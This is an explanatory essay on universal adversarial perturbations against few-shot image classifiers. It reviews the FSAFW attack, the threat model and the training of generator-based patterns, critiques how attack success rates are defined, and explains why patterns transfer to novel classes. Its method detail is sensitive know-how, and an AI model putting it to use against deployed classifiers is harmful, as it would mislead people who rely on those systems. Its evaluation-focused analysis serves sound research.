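# Universal adversarial perturbations against few-shot image classifiers, and their transfer to novel classes

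## What is a few-shot classifier, and what is a universal perturbation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most pictures it is added to. Researchers first found such patterns for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. A few-shot classifier instead learns new classes from a handful of labelled images, sometimes one per class, and may later learn a different set. An attacker who prepares a pattern in advance therefore knows neither the classes nor the finished classifier. In *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024) try to make a pattern that works without that knowledge.

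### One task from start to finish

A few-shot classifier has two parts. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. After good training, it produces similar vectors for images of the same kind of thing. A much smaller part, often called the head, turns the vector into a label. The encoder needs many training images, which come from the base classes. Mini-ImageNet, a standard benchmark, has 64 base classes with 600 images each.

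Suppose a user wants to tell apart five kinds of thing that were not among those 64, and has one labelled photograph of each. Mini-ImageNet sets aside 20 classes for testing this. The tester draws five of them at random (the novel classes) and takes one labelled image from each to form the support set. Other images of the same five classes, with their labels hidden, form the query set, and the classifier has to assign each query image to one of the five classes. This is a 5-way 1-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each.

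The score on a single task is unreliable, because an odd support photograph or two lookalike classes can ruin it, so testers average over many tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, used 600 tasks with 16 queries per class, and Hu and colleagues used 2,000 tasks.

Random guessing gives 20% accuracy on a five-way task. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, reached 49.4% on mini-ImageNet with one example per class and 68.2% with five, using a small four-layer encoder. Deeper encoders do better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) reached 62.8% with one example per class, using a simple method on a 12-layer network, in *LibFewShot*, a software library that re-implements eighteen few-shot methods. So a 1-shot classifier misclassifies a large share of its queries even without an attack.

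Snell and colleagues give the usual reason for not retraining the whole network on the five photographs, which is that it would severely overfit. It would fit those pictures but learn little about their classes. The six methods that Hu and colleagues attacked all leave the encoder unchanged when given a new task, which helps an attacker greatly.

### Three ways of adapting

Hu and colleagues downloaded all six kinds of model from LibFewShot. The library sorts them into three families.

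**Fine-tuning a new head.** Chen and colleagues supplied two methods under the modest names Baseline and Baseline++. They first train the encoder together with an ordinary 64-way head on the base classes. When a task arrives they discard that head, freeze the encoder and train a new five-way head on the support set, for 100 short rounds. In Baseline the new head holds one weight vector per class and scores a query by the inner product of its feature vector with each. Baseline++ scores by cosine similarity instead, so only the angle between the two vectors counts and their lengths drop out. Chen and colleagues chose this because it pushes images of one class closer together during training. (Hu and colleagues credit both methods to Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, who also argued for fine-tuning as a strong baseline, but the names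 come from Chen and colleagues.)

**Meta-learning** trains a model on simulated few-shot tasks, called episodes. In each episode, the trainer draws a few base classes, treats them as new, splits their images into a small support set and a small query set, and adjusts the model so that it classifies the query images well after learning from the support images. Training repeats this for many thousands of episodes. MAML, the best-known method of this kind, adapts the whole network to each episode with a few gradient steps. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) asked whether MAML succeeds because the network changes a lot for each task or because its features already suit new tasks. They froze layers and compared internal representations, and the results strongly favoured the second explanation. They therefore simplified MAML into ANIL ("almost no inner loop"),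 which adapts only the head to each task.

R2D2, from Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, goes without gradient steps at adaptation. It computes the head in one go by ridge regression:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The rows of $X$ are the feature vectors of the support images, $Y$ holds their labels as zeros and ones, $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, and $W$ is the new head. A standard algebraic identity makes it possible to compute $W$ by inverting a matrix with one row per support image, which is five by five for a 5-way 1-shot task, instead of one with 72,576 rows, the length of each feature vector.

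**Comparing features.** The last family, metric learning, trains no head. ProtoNet (Snell and colleagues) averages the support vectors of each class and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. *Revisiting Local Descriptor based Image-to-Class Measure for Few-shot Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents DN4, which avoids averaging because averaging loses detail that a few examples cannot restore. DN4 keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image, 441 of them for an 84 by 84 pixel picture. To score a class, it finds the patches most similar to each query patch among all the class's support images and adds up the cosine similarities. It then picks the class with the largest sum.

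What an attacker gets by downloading one of these models depends on the method. Baseline and Baseline++ include the 64-way head from training, which the user will discard. ANIL includes a trained starting point for a head, which the user will change. Its outputs do not stand for particular classes, because the training episodes assign labels at random. R2D2, ProtoNet and DN4 have no fixed classifier until a support set exists, and Hu and colleagues point out that some older attack methods need one and so cannot run on these three. For all six methods, an attacker who works in advance does not have the five-way classifier that will receive the perturbed images.

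### Classification by prototypes

The average that ProtoNet uses is called a prototype, and it matters beyond that one model because Hu and colleagues build their attack on it. Write $f_e$ for the encoder and $N_k$ for the number of support images in class $k$. The prototype of the class is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{(x,y)\in S,\; y=k} f_e(x)$$

where $S$ is the support set. With one shot there is nothing to average, and the prototype is simply the feature vector of the one support image. To classify a query $x$, compute its similarity $D$ to each prototype and turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

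$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{D(f_e(x),\,c_k)}}{\sum_{k'} e^{D(f_e(x),\,c_{k'})}}$$

Hu and colleagues take $D$ to be cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. If a query has similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the five prototypes, the classifier assigns it to the first class with a probability of only about 28%, hardly above the 20% of a random guess. The probability is this low because the cosine has a narrow range. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine by a learned factor, while Hu and colleagues write the formula without one. The factor doesn't change which class wins, but it affects the strength of the error signal during training.

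Hu and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues for cosine similarity, but Snell and colleagues argued for squared Euclidean distance, which did much better than cosine in their networks. Their result applies to encoders trained through prototypes. For an encoder trained as an ordinary classifier, cosine seems to do fine. When an ablation in *Meta-Baseline* (2020) replaced the fine-tuned head of Baseline++ with the nearest class mean by cosine, 1-shot accuracy went from 50.8% to 52.2% (each ± about 0.8 points). Prototypes are therefore roughly as good a classifier as a head fitted to the same support images, so they are a reasonable substitute for an attacker who lacks the user's head.

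### From one image to all images

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though it looks the same to a person. Usually the attacker has full knowledge of the model and computes the change for a single image by solving an optimisation problem, which must be solved again for each new image.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change that would serve for nearly all images. Let $\mu$ be a distribution of images and $\hat k(x)$ the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. A perturbation $v$ is universal if it satisfies two conditions:

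$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The left condition limits the size of the perturbation to at most $\xi$. The right condition requires the predicted label to change for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. It compares the classifier's predicted labels before and after the perturbation, whether or not either matches the true label.

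Whether a perturbation counts as "small" depends on the choice of norm. Most of this work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value in the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set the limit at 10, for pixel values from 0 to 255, because it is small compared with the images, whose largest value averages about 250. They describe the result as "quasi-imperceptible". The limit is a convention; *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists it as a popular choice, and Hu and colleagues also use it. Under this limit, a red value of 120 can change to anything from 110 to 130. That is a change of up to about 4% of the range, but the attacker can change every value at once, and a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 of them.

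Their procedure for finding the pattern $v$ goes through a set of images one at a time. It skips any image whose label $v$ already changes. For each of the others, it finds the smallest additional change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to $v$, and trims $v$ back to the size limit. After several passes over 10,000 ImageNet training images, the patterns changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of unseen ImageNet images, depending on the network. Each network had the same thousand classes when its pattern was computed and when it was tested.

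### A network that outputs the pattern

Later attacks, including the one by Hu and colleagues, train a second neural network to produce the pattern. This generator, $g_\theta$, takes a vector $z$ of random numbers and outputs an array with the shape of an image. The generator's weights $\theta$ store everything the attacker learns about the victim, and $z$ serves only as an input that carries no information.

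Training goes like this. Take an image $x$ with label $y$, add the generator's current output, run the sum through the victim model $f$, and measure how wrong the answer is by the cross-entropy $H$, a standard measure of classification error. The generator's weights then move so as to make that error larger, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -H\big(f(x+g_\theta(z)),\, y\big)$$

The victim's weights stay fixed, and the victim is used only to pass the error signal back to the generator. Since the generator never receives $x$ as an input, it cannot tailor its output to one picture and can lower the loss only by producing a pattern that disrupts the classification of many pictures at once. The output must stay within the same limit of 10 throughout. When training ends, one pass through the generator produces the pattern, and the attacker no longer needs the generator.

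The formula is also hard to apply to few-shot learning because it requires $f$, a complete classifier with a head, and $y$, a label in that classifier's list. GAP, a generator method from 2018 that Hu and colleagues take as their starting point, assumes both, but an attacker targeting ProtoNet has no $f$ to use. Hu and colleagues' own method, FSAFW, therefore builds a temporary prototype classifier from the attacker's images.

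### What the attacker has and lacks

Hu and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy of the pre-trained victim model, including all its weights, for example from a public repository. The attacker does not have the model's training images or know which few-shot tasks will follow. The attacker makes one pattern and adds it to every query image. The support images stay clean, so the user's classifier is the same as it would be without an attack.

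The attacker still needs some images to make the pattern, and uses whatever labelled images are available as a proxy dataset. These may show quite different things from both the base classes and the novel classes.

The first assumption is easy to accept, since people publish encoders and others build on them. The assumption that the attacker can access every query before it reaches the classifier is stronger, and Hu and colleagues take it as given.

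Two similar attacks are easy to confuse with this one. The first makes the pattern from the base classes themselves, as Hu and colleagues do in some of their experiments. They say that a real attacker could not do this, and the first such experiment tested whether images closer to the victim's training data give a pattern that transfers better. Their main results also include runs where the proxy images come from the same training split as the victim's. Results from any of these runs assume an attacker with more access than the threat model allows. The second attack is tampering with the support set, where the attacker corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. This requires access to the user's few labelled images at the moment of adaptation, and it damages the classifier itself.

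### The three datasets

Nearly all the results for attacks on few-shot classifiers come from three datasets. Each has separate classes for training the encoder, tuning (validation) and the novel tasks.

| Dataset | Drawn from | Images | Pixels | Base / validation / novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | ImageNet | 60,000 | 84 × 84 | 64 / 16 / 20 |
| tiered-ImageNet | ImageNet | 779,165 | 84 × 84 | 351 / 97 / 160 |
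| CIFAR-FS | CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 32 × 32 | 64 / 16 / 20 |

ImageNet is a very large set of labelled photographs whose classes form a hierarchy. Mini-ImageNet splits its classes at random, so a novel class may well be closely related to a base class. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) introduced tiered-ImageNet, which avoids this by grouping its 608 classes into 34 broad categories and assigning whole categories to training (20), validation (6) or testing (8). The novel classes are therefore less like anything the encoder trained on. Bertinetto and colleagues made CIFAR-FS from CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images, partly because small images make experiments fast, though they note that the low resolution also makes the task harder.

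The victim models in Hu and colleagues' study were trained on mini-ImageNet or tiered-ImageNet. In comparisons with other attacks, the proxy dataset is CIFAR-FS, which fits the threat model best because its images come from a different collection. Each ImageNet subset also serves as a proxy for victims trained on the other, but this setup calls for some caution. Hu and colleagues use only the training part of each proxy dataset so that the attacker gains no knowledge of the downstream images. That is enough within one dataset, but mini-ImageNet and tiered-ImageNet are separate selections from ImageNet, each with its own split, so a class that is novel in one may be a training class in the other.

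## What does the attack success rate measure in a five-way task?

Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.56% for FSAFW and 47.71% for the older GAP method, against the Baseline model on 5-way 1-shot tasks with CIFAR-FS as the proxy dataset. These figures are not necessarily the share of queries that each attack changed from right to wrong, because a one-shot classifier gets many queries wrong before any attack, and an attack can also turn one wrong answer into another. Even a five-way classifier that guesses at random is right about one time in five.

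Hu and colleagues describe the attack success rate (ASR) as "the success rate of the UAP in fooling the classifier", but neither their paper nor their conference slides give a formula. Their code would show how they calculated it. They wrote in the paper's checklist that they would release the code, but their conference page lists only the paper, slides, a poster and the reviews. At least three definitions fit their description.

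### Three ways to count a success

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the query images and $y_i$ their true labels. Let $h$ be the classifier after it has adapted to the support set, and $\delta$ the universal pattern. The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The **fooling rate** is the share of predictions that change:

$$F=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[h(x_i+\delta)\neq h(x_i)\big]$$

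Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a UAP using this quantity, which counts a wrong answer corrected by the pattern as a success for the attacker.

The **attacked error** is the share of perturbed queries that the classifier gets wrong:

$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[h(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]$$

This is just 100% minus the accuracy on perturbed images. What the classifier did with the clean images doesn't enter into it.

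The **loss rate** looks only at queries that the classifier got right, and is the share of those that become wrong:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } h(x_i+\delta)\neq y_i\big]}{\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]}$$

In a hypothetical five-way task with 100 queries, 20 from each class, the classifier gets 60 right on clean images and 35 right under attack.

| | Right under attack | Same wrong label as before | New wrong label | Total |
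|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 30 | – | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 35 | 25 | 40 | 100 |

The prediction changes for 30 + 5 + 10 queries, so the fooling rate is 45%. The attacked error is 25 + 40, or 65%. The attack makes 30 of the 60 right answers wrong, so the loss rate is 50%. A paper could honestly report any of these three rates as the success rate of the same pattern on the same task.

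The fooling rate and the attacked error agree on queries that the classifier first got right, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong. They can differ only on the 40 queries that were wrong to begin with. The 25 that keep their wrong label count towards the attacked error but not the fooling rate, while the 5 that the attack happens to correct count towards the fooling rate but not the attacked error. The attacked error is therefore 20 points higher. In general, the gap can't be larger than the error on clean images (the clean error).

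For an accurate classifier, then, the choice of metric hardly matters. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), who introduced GAP in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, define accuracy and fooling ratio separately but remark that the two are highly correlated, because the researchers assume a model that is accurate on natural images. A one-shot classifier that is wrong on two clean queries in five does not meet that assumption, so the two numbers can differ widely.

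### Why so many results sit near 80%

Suppose the pattern drives every query into the same class. If the task is balanced, meaning that each of its $N$ classes supplies the same number of queries, the classifier is right on exactly the $1/N$ of queries that belong there. The attacked error is therefore

$$1-\frac1N$$

which is 80% for 5 classes, 90% for 10, 98.4% for 64 and 99.9% for 1,000. A classifier that guesses at random has the same expected error.

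Random guessing also gives an expected 80% under the other two definitions, fooling rate and loss rate, because a random label differs from any given label, whether the true one or the earlier prediction, four times out of five. If the classifier puts every query in one class, the fooling rate is the share of queries it had not already put in that class, and the loss rate is the share of its right answers that belonged to other classes. Both are roughly 80% when the clean predictions and the right answers are spread evenly across the classes. An ASR near 80% on a five-way task therefore suggests a classifier reduced to chance whichever formula was used, and so doesn't help identify the formula.

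Hu and colleagues' two main tables for FSAFW contain 144 attack success rates. Of these, 35 fall between 78% and 80%, and only five are higher, all from 1-shot tasks. The highest of the 72 results for 5-shot tasks is 79.83%.

The ASR can still exceed 80%. An attacker who could push every query out of its own class would reach 100%. Even a single pattern can pass 80% if it sends most queries to class A and sends the queries that really belong to class A elsewhere. FSAFW's 81.56%, read as an attacked error, means an accuracy of 18.44%, slightly worse than guessing. Pushing accuracy below 20% gains an attacker little, since the classifier is already useless at that point. Two late refinements of FSAFW's training loss therefore made little practical difference on this reading. They raised its ASR from 80.04% to 81.56%, but accuracy was already below chance before either was added.

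Attacks on other kinds of classifier show the same dependence on the number of classes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, present AdvEncoder, an attack on pre-trained encoders. One version of it pastes a small visible patch over 3% of the image. Against fourteen encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, the patch scored between 88% and 92% when the downstream task was CIFAR10, which has ten classes, and between 98% and a little over 99% when the task was ImageNet with its thousand. It would be easy to conclude that ImageNet classifiers are the more fragile, but a patch that flattened both kinds of classifier equally would produce almost exactly these numbers. (Zhou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a changed prediction, which points to the fooling rate. Their definition of ASR, though, is that it "indicates the attack success rate".)

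*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of collapse onto one class. Its attack makes a separate perturbation for each image, rather than one universal pattern, and tries to steer every image to a class the attacker chooses. The paper reports the share of perturbed images that receive the target label and the share that the classifier still labels correctly. With CIFAR10 as both the attacker's data and the downstream task, at least 99.98% of images received the target label for each of ten encoders, and accuracy was 10.21% for all ten. The encoders were trained quite differently, but their accuracies match because, when nearly every image receives the target label, accuracy depends only on how many test images belong to that class.

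When classes differ in size, the error after complete collapse is 1 minus the target class's share of the images, rather than $1-1/N$. Lei and colleagues' other datasets show the difference. STL10 and ANIMALS10 both have ten classes, but complete collapse left an accuracy of 9.99% on STL10 and only 6.48% on ANIMALS10, so the error on ANIMALS10 was 93.52% and not 90%. In few-shot tasks, $1-1/N$ holds because the tester draws the same number of queries from each class.

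Comparing tasks with different numbers of classes needs care for the same reason. Hu and colleagues compare GAP's few-shot results with the 89.43% it achieved "in the traditional scenario". That figure is the mean of three fooling rates (93.9%, 94.9% and 79.5%) that Poursaeed and colleagues measured on ImageNet classifiers with a thousand classes. Collapse would score 99.9% there and 80% on a five-way task, so the ASR could fall by some 20 points without the attack becoming any less destructive. The three fooling rates also come from experiments that limited the pattern's $\ell_2$ norm, which depends on the sum of all the squared changes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 that Hu and colleagues use, Poursaeed and colleagues reported between 80.1% and 83.7%. A fairer starting point is therefore around 82%, which shrinks the drop by about another seven points. A large drop remains even so,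 because 47.71% is also far below the 80% that collapse would score.

### The errors that were there before the attack

If the attack success rate (ASR) is the error rate on perturbed images, a perturbation that has no effect on a classifier with 55% accuracy still has an ASR of 45%. In a table of results, this could look like a reasonably effective attack.

This starting value also depends on the task. Li and colleagues tested one of the methods in LibFewShot, a logistic regression on normalised feature vectors, with one example per class and different numbers of classes. Its accuracy was 61.61% on five classes, 45.85% on ten, 37.72% on fifteen and 32.47% on twenty. Adding classes alone therefore raised the clean error from 38% to 68%. With five examples per class instead of one, accuracy on five classes rose to 78.80%. An attack whose effect never changed would therefore appear stronger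 on tasks with more classes and weaker on tasks with more examples per class.

Hu and colleagues do not report clean accuracies for their victim models, so the next table uses those Li and colleagues report for the same LibFewShot methods, with a 12-layer encoder trained on mini-ImageNet. It lists them beside the ASRs on 5-way 1-shot tasks with CIFAR-FS as the proxy. UAN is another early attack that uses a generator. All figures are percentages.

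| Victim | Clean accuracy (Li and colleagues) | Clean error | ASR of UAN | ASR of GAP | ASR of FSAFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.39 | 43.61 | 52.27 | 47.71 | 81.56 |
| Baseline++ | 58.79 | 41.21 | 47.68 | 49.40 | 58.94 |
| ANIL | 52.77 | 47.23 | 43.64 | 66.47 | 77.84 |

If GAP's 47.71% attack success rate against Baseline is the error rate under attack, then GAP would have had almost no effect, lowering accuracy by only 4.1 points, from 56.39% to 52.29%.

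If 47.71% were the share of right answers that the classifier lost, the attack would be much more serious. The classifier would have kept its right answers on 29.5% of the images, so its accuracy would be at least 29.5%, and higher if the pattern happened to correct any wrong answers.

If the number is a fooling rate, it tells us very little about accuracy under attack. If every change fell on a right answer, accuracy would drop to 8.7%. If the changes instead corrected every wrong answer and spoiled only a few right ones, accuracy would rise to 95.9%. The second case is arithmetically possible, though no real attack would behave that way.

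The ANIL row is a clue to which definition Hu and colleagues used. UAN's ASR of 43.64% is lower than the clean error of 47.23%, so if ASR is the error rate under attack, the attack made the classifier more accurate. Two other ASRs are also below the clean error. When Hu and colleagues ran UAN with Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, as the proxy dataset, its ASR against ANIL was 37.58%, nearly ten points below the clean error. PAP, an attack that strengthens the activity of an encoder's early layers, scored 37.70% against ProtoNet, whose clean error in Li and colleagues' table is 42.90%.

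The obvious explanation is that the downloaded models were more accurate than the ones in the table. This is possible for ProtoNet. Its accuracy would have to be at least 62.30%, against 57.10% in the main table, and Li and colleagues reached 63.56% with ProtoNet by first training the encoder as an ordinary classifier. The explanation is less plausible for ANIL, which would need at least 62.42%. The best 1-shot accuracy that Li and colleagues report for ANIL on mini-ImageNet, with any encoder, is 52.96%.

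So ASR is probably not the plain attacked error. The fooling rate seems more likely than the loss rate, because of the word "fooling" and because Hu and colleagues compare their values directly with GAP's published fooling rates. But the loss rate would fit the same numbers, and the attacked error could still fit them if the model weights were different. The code would settle which measure was used. A single row of results with no perturbation added would show whether it was the attacked error, which would be around 44% against Baseline, while the fooling rate and the loss rate would both be 0%.

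Some comparisons don't depend on which definition of ASR is used. When two attacks are tested on the same victim and the same kind of task, the clean error is the same for both and cancels when one ASR is subtracted from the other. Hu and colleagues' headline gain of 16.49 points is one example, since it compares the finished FSAFW with their own starting version, using the same victim and proxy dataset. FSAFW also beats GAP in each row of the table above under any of the three definitions. The raw ASRs don't support comparisons down a column, between 1-shot and 5-shot tasks, or between a five-way task and ImageNet.

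### A score that starts at zero

A better score for those comparisons would be 0 when the attack does nothing and 1 when it reduces the classifier to chance. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on clean queries and $A_\delta$ the accuracy on perturbed ones. The normalised drop is

$$D=\frac{A_0-A_\delta}{A_0-\frac1N}$$

The numerator is the drop in accuracy caused by the attack, and the denominator is how far accuracy was above chance before the attack. In the invented task above, accuracy falls from 60% to 35%. The attack removes 25 of the 40 points above chance, so $D$ is 62.5%. A value above 100% means that accuracy under attack is below chance.

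Normalising the accuracy drop can reverse a ranking. GAP's ASR against Baseline is 47.71% on 1-shot tasks and 40.94% on 5-shot tasks, which suggests that extra examples protect the classifier. Li and colleagues report a clean 5-shot accuracy of 76.18% for Baseline. If the ASRs are error rates under attack, that accuracy would fall to 59.06%, a normalised drop of 30%, compared with 11% on 1-shot tasks. The normalised drop would be nearly three times as large with five examples, even though the ASR is lower. FSAFW's normalised drops would be 104% and 98%, so the two measures would largely agree for that attack. Normalisation matters most for attacks of moderate strength.

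$D$ has its own weaknesses. When clean accuracy is close to chance, the denominator is close to zero and $D$ varies wildly. This happens in individual 1-shot tasks with an unlucky support image, so it is safer to average the accuracies over all tasks before dividing. And because $D$ uses only accuracies, it doesn't show whether the pattern sends all the queries to one class or scatters them at random. Counting how often each label appears under attack would show this, and takes almost no extra work.

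### Intervals and a missing control

Hu and colleagues give each ASR as a mean over 2,000 tasks with a 95% confidence interval, such as 81.56% ± 0.29. The usual formula for the half-width is

$$1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $s$ is the standard deviation of the ASR from task to task. Working backwards from ± 0.29 gives an $s$ of about 6.6 points. A user who faces one particular task should therefore expect the result to land several points to either side of the mean, and the narrow interval comes from averaging over so many tasks.

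If the pattern sent all of each task's queries to one class, the attacked error would be exactly 80% every time and the interval would be ± 0. So if ASR is the attacked error, the nonzero spread means that FSAFW does not collapse every task completely, even though its average is so close to 80%. With the other two definitions, complete collapse would still leave some spread, because clean predictions differ from task to task.

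The interval reflects only the random choice of classes and images for each task. All 2,000 tasks on mini-ImageNet draw from the same 20 novel classes and 12,000 images. There are 15,504 ways to choose five classes from 20, so the tasks differ only in how they combine the same classes and images. Running more tasks would narrow the interval further, but it wouldn't show how well the pattern works on classes outside those 20.

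Chance also affects the pattern itself. The generator starts from random weights and trains on a random sequence of images, so a second run would give a different pattern and a somewhat different ASR. The victim for each method is a single set of downloaded weights, and weights from another training run might be easier or harder to fool. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs of either kind. This hardly matters for the 30-point gap between FSAFW and GAP, but it does matter for the first of the two late refinements of the training loss, which raised the ASR from 80.04% to 80.72%. The two intervals (± 0.30 each) don't overlap, but we don't know whether two runs of the generator would ordinarily differ by 0.68 points.

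Hu and colleagues also leave out a simple control, random noise of the same size as the perturbation. Noise alone lowers a classifier's accuracy. For example, when Zhou and colleagues tried Gaussian noise as a defence against AdvEncoder, the model's accuracy fell significantly as they added more. A one-shot classifier should be especially sensitive to noise, since its top two classes often have close scores and a small random change can switch the prediction. If ASR is the fooling rate, each switch counts as a success, even when one wrong label replaces another and accuracy doesn't change.

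The random noise has to match the trained pattern in typical size as well as in its limit. Values drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 respect the $\ell_\infty$ bound, but their root-mean-square size is only about 5.8. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that a generator trained under this bound produces a pattern that reaches the maximum at each pixel. The fair comparison is therefore noise that equals +10 or −10 everywhere, with random signs. Shuffling the pixels of the trained pattern would be a further check, because it keeps all the values and changes only their arrangement.

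With such a row in the table, the accuracy under noise could replace the clean accuracy in the normalised drop. If noise alone takes the invented classifier from 60% to 55% and the trained pattern takes it to 35%, the pattern's design accounts for 20 of the remaining 35 points above chance, or 57%. The control would probably make little difference for FSAFW at 81.56%, but it could make a large difference for UAN at 43.64% and GAP at 47.71%, because the published tables don't show whether those two patterns do better than noise.

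## Why can one pattern fool classes it was not made for?

Base and novel classes share an encoder, and the user's new classifier receives only that encoder's feature vectors. If the pattern moves most feature vectors in roughly the same direction, it should disturb almost any classifier that uses them, including one built after the attacker made the pattern.

The algebra is simplest for a head that scores each class by an inner product, as Baseline does. Let $w_k$ be the head's weight vector for class $k$, and suppose the pattern adds the same vector $d$ to every feature vector. The score of class $k$ becomes

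$$w_k^\top\big(f_e(x)+d\big)=w_k^\top f_e(x)+w_k^\top d$$

The last term does not depend on the image, so each class gets a fixed bonus or penalty on every query. If $d$ is long enough, the classifier assigns every query to the class with the largest bonus. The attacker can't choose that class in advance, because it depends on which classes the user picks.

### An example in two dimensions

In a simple example, five prototypes lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, with one query exactly on each. Classification by cosine similarity assigns each query to the prototype nearest in angle, so all five predictions are right. Every query then moves by the same amount in the 0-degree direction, while the prototypes stay where they are.

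| Query starts at | Angle after a shift of 0.5 | Predicted class | Angle after a shift of 2 | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 72° | 49.6° | 72° | 22.4° | 0° |
| 144° | 117.7° | 144° | 26.3° | 0° |
| 216° | 242.3° | 216° | 333.7° | 0° |
| 288° | 310.4° | 288° | 337.6° | 0° |

The short shift moves four of the queries by more than 20 degrees but changes no prediction, because each stays within 36 degrees of its own prototype. The long shift causes all five to be classified as the first class. Accuracy falls to 20%, and the only query still classified correctly is the one whose class lies in the direction of the shift.

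The queries from 144 and 216 degrees switch to a neighbouring wrong class at a length of about 0.62, and those from 72 and 288 degrees switch to the first class at a length of 1. Accuracy has then fallen to 20%, but the predictions still cover three classes. All five queries land in the first class only beyond a length of about 1.62. An attacked error of $1-1/N$ can therefore occur even when the pattern doesn't send every query to one class.

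The direction of a shift matters as much as its length. If we add a third dimension to the example and shift the queries straight up, out of the plane of the circle, no prediction changes, however long the shift is, because it lowers a query's similarity to all the prototypes in the same proportion. The differences between five prototypes span at most four dimensions, so in a feature space of 1,000 dimensions, a random shift has on average only 0.4% of its squared length in directions that can affect the ranking. A common shift that fools the classifier on many different tasks must point along directions that the encoder uses to tell images apart, and the novel classes must differ along some of those same directions.

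### If the support images carry the pattern too

Now add the same shift $d$ to the support images as well. Each prototype is an average of support vectors, so it moves by $d$ too, and the shift drops out of the Euclidean distance:

$$\big\|(f_e(x)+d)-(c_k+d)\big\|=\big\|f_e(x)-c_k\big\|$$

A classifier that uses Euclidean distance, as the original ProtoNet does, would make the same predictions with the pattern as without it. Cosine similarity gives only partial protection. In the example, a shift of 2 leaves each query on its own prototype and correctly classified, but it shrinks the angle between the second and third prototypes from 72 degrees to less than 4. Ordinary queries, which lie some distance from their prototypes, would have almost no margin left.

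So the attack relies on the support images being clean while the queries are perturbed. The threat model of Hu and colleagues guarantees this difference. A patterned film stuck on the user's camera lens would not guarantee it if the user took the support photographs through the same lens.

### How much of the shift is common?

A real encoder is not linear, and the shift varies from image to image. For a small pattern $\delta$,

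$$f_e(x+\delta)-f_e(x)\approx J(x)\,\delta$$

where $J(x)$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. In a linear encoder $J$ would be the same for every image and the shift would be exactly common. Real encoders contain units that output zero for some images and not for others, so $J$ changes with the image.

An experiment by Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They first attacked VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation tailored to each image. Each perturbation used the network's response near its image to lower the predicted class's score relative to the average of the others, and the attack succeeded on 96.23% of images. They then computed the perturbations from a linear copy of the network, which had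 the same weights but no activation functions. The copy responds to a perturbation in the same way whatever the image, so it gives one pattern per class instead of one per image. Success against the real network fell to 46.00%, compared with 8–10% for random perturbations. The shared part of the response is therefore enough for a substantial attack, though a much weaker one than tailoring the perturbation to each image. The linear copy is a crude stand-in for the network's average response, so a better common pattern could do more. On a small network for handwritten digits, the same replacement raised success from 81.45% to 87.49%.

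Gupta and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each test image and found that a few directions accounted for most of them. Random mixtures of the top five directions fooled the digit network on 36% of images. After they retrained the network on attacked images, the perturbations no longer shared a few directions, and the same kind of mixture fooled it on only 1.7%. This is good evidence that universal patterns exploit shared directions, but it is limited to pixel space and a classifier with ten fixed classes.

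### Where the shared directions could come from

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, look for the pattern that a hidden layer amplifies most. Over a batch of images $x_j$ they maximise

$$\sum_j \big\|J_i(x_j)\,\delta\big\|_q^q \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = L$$

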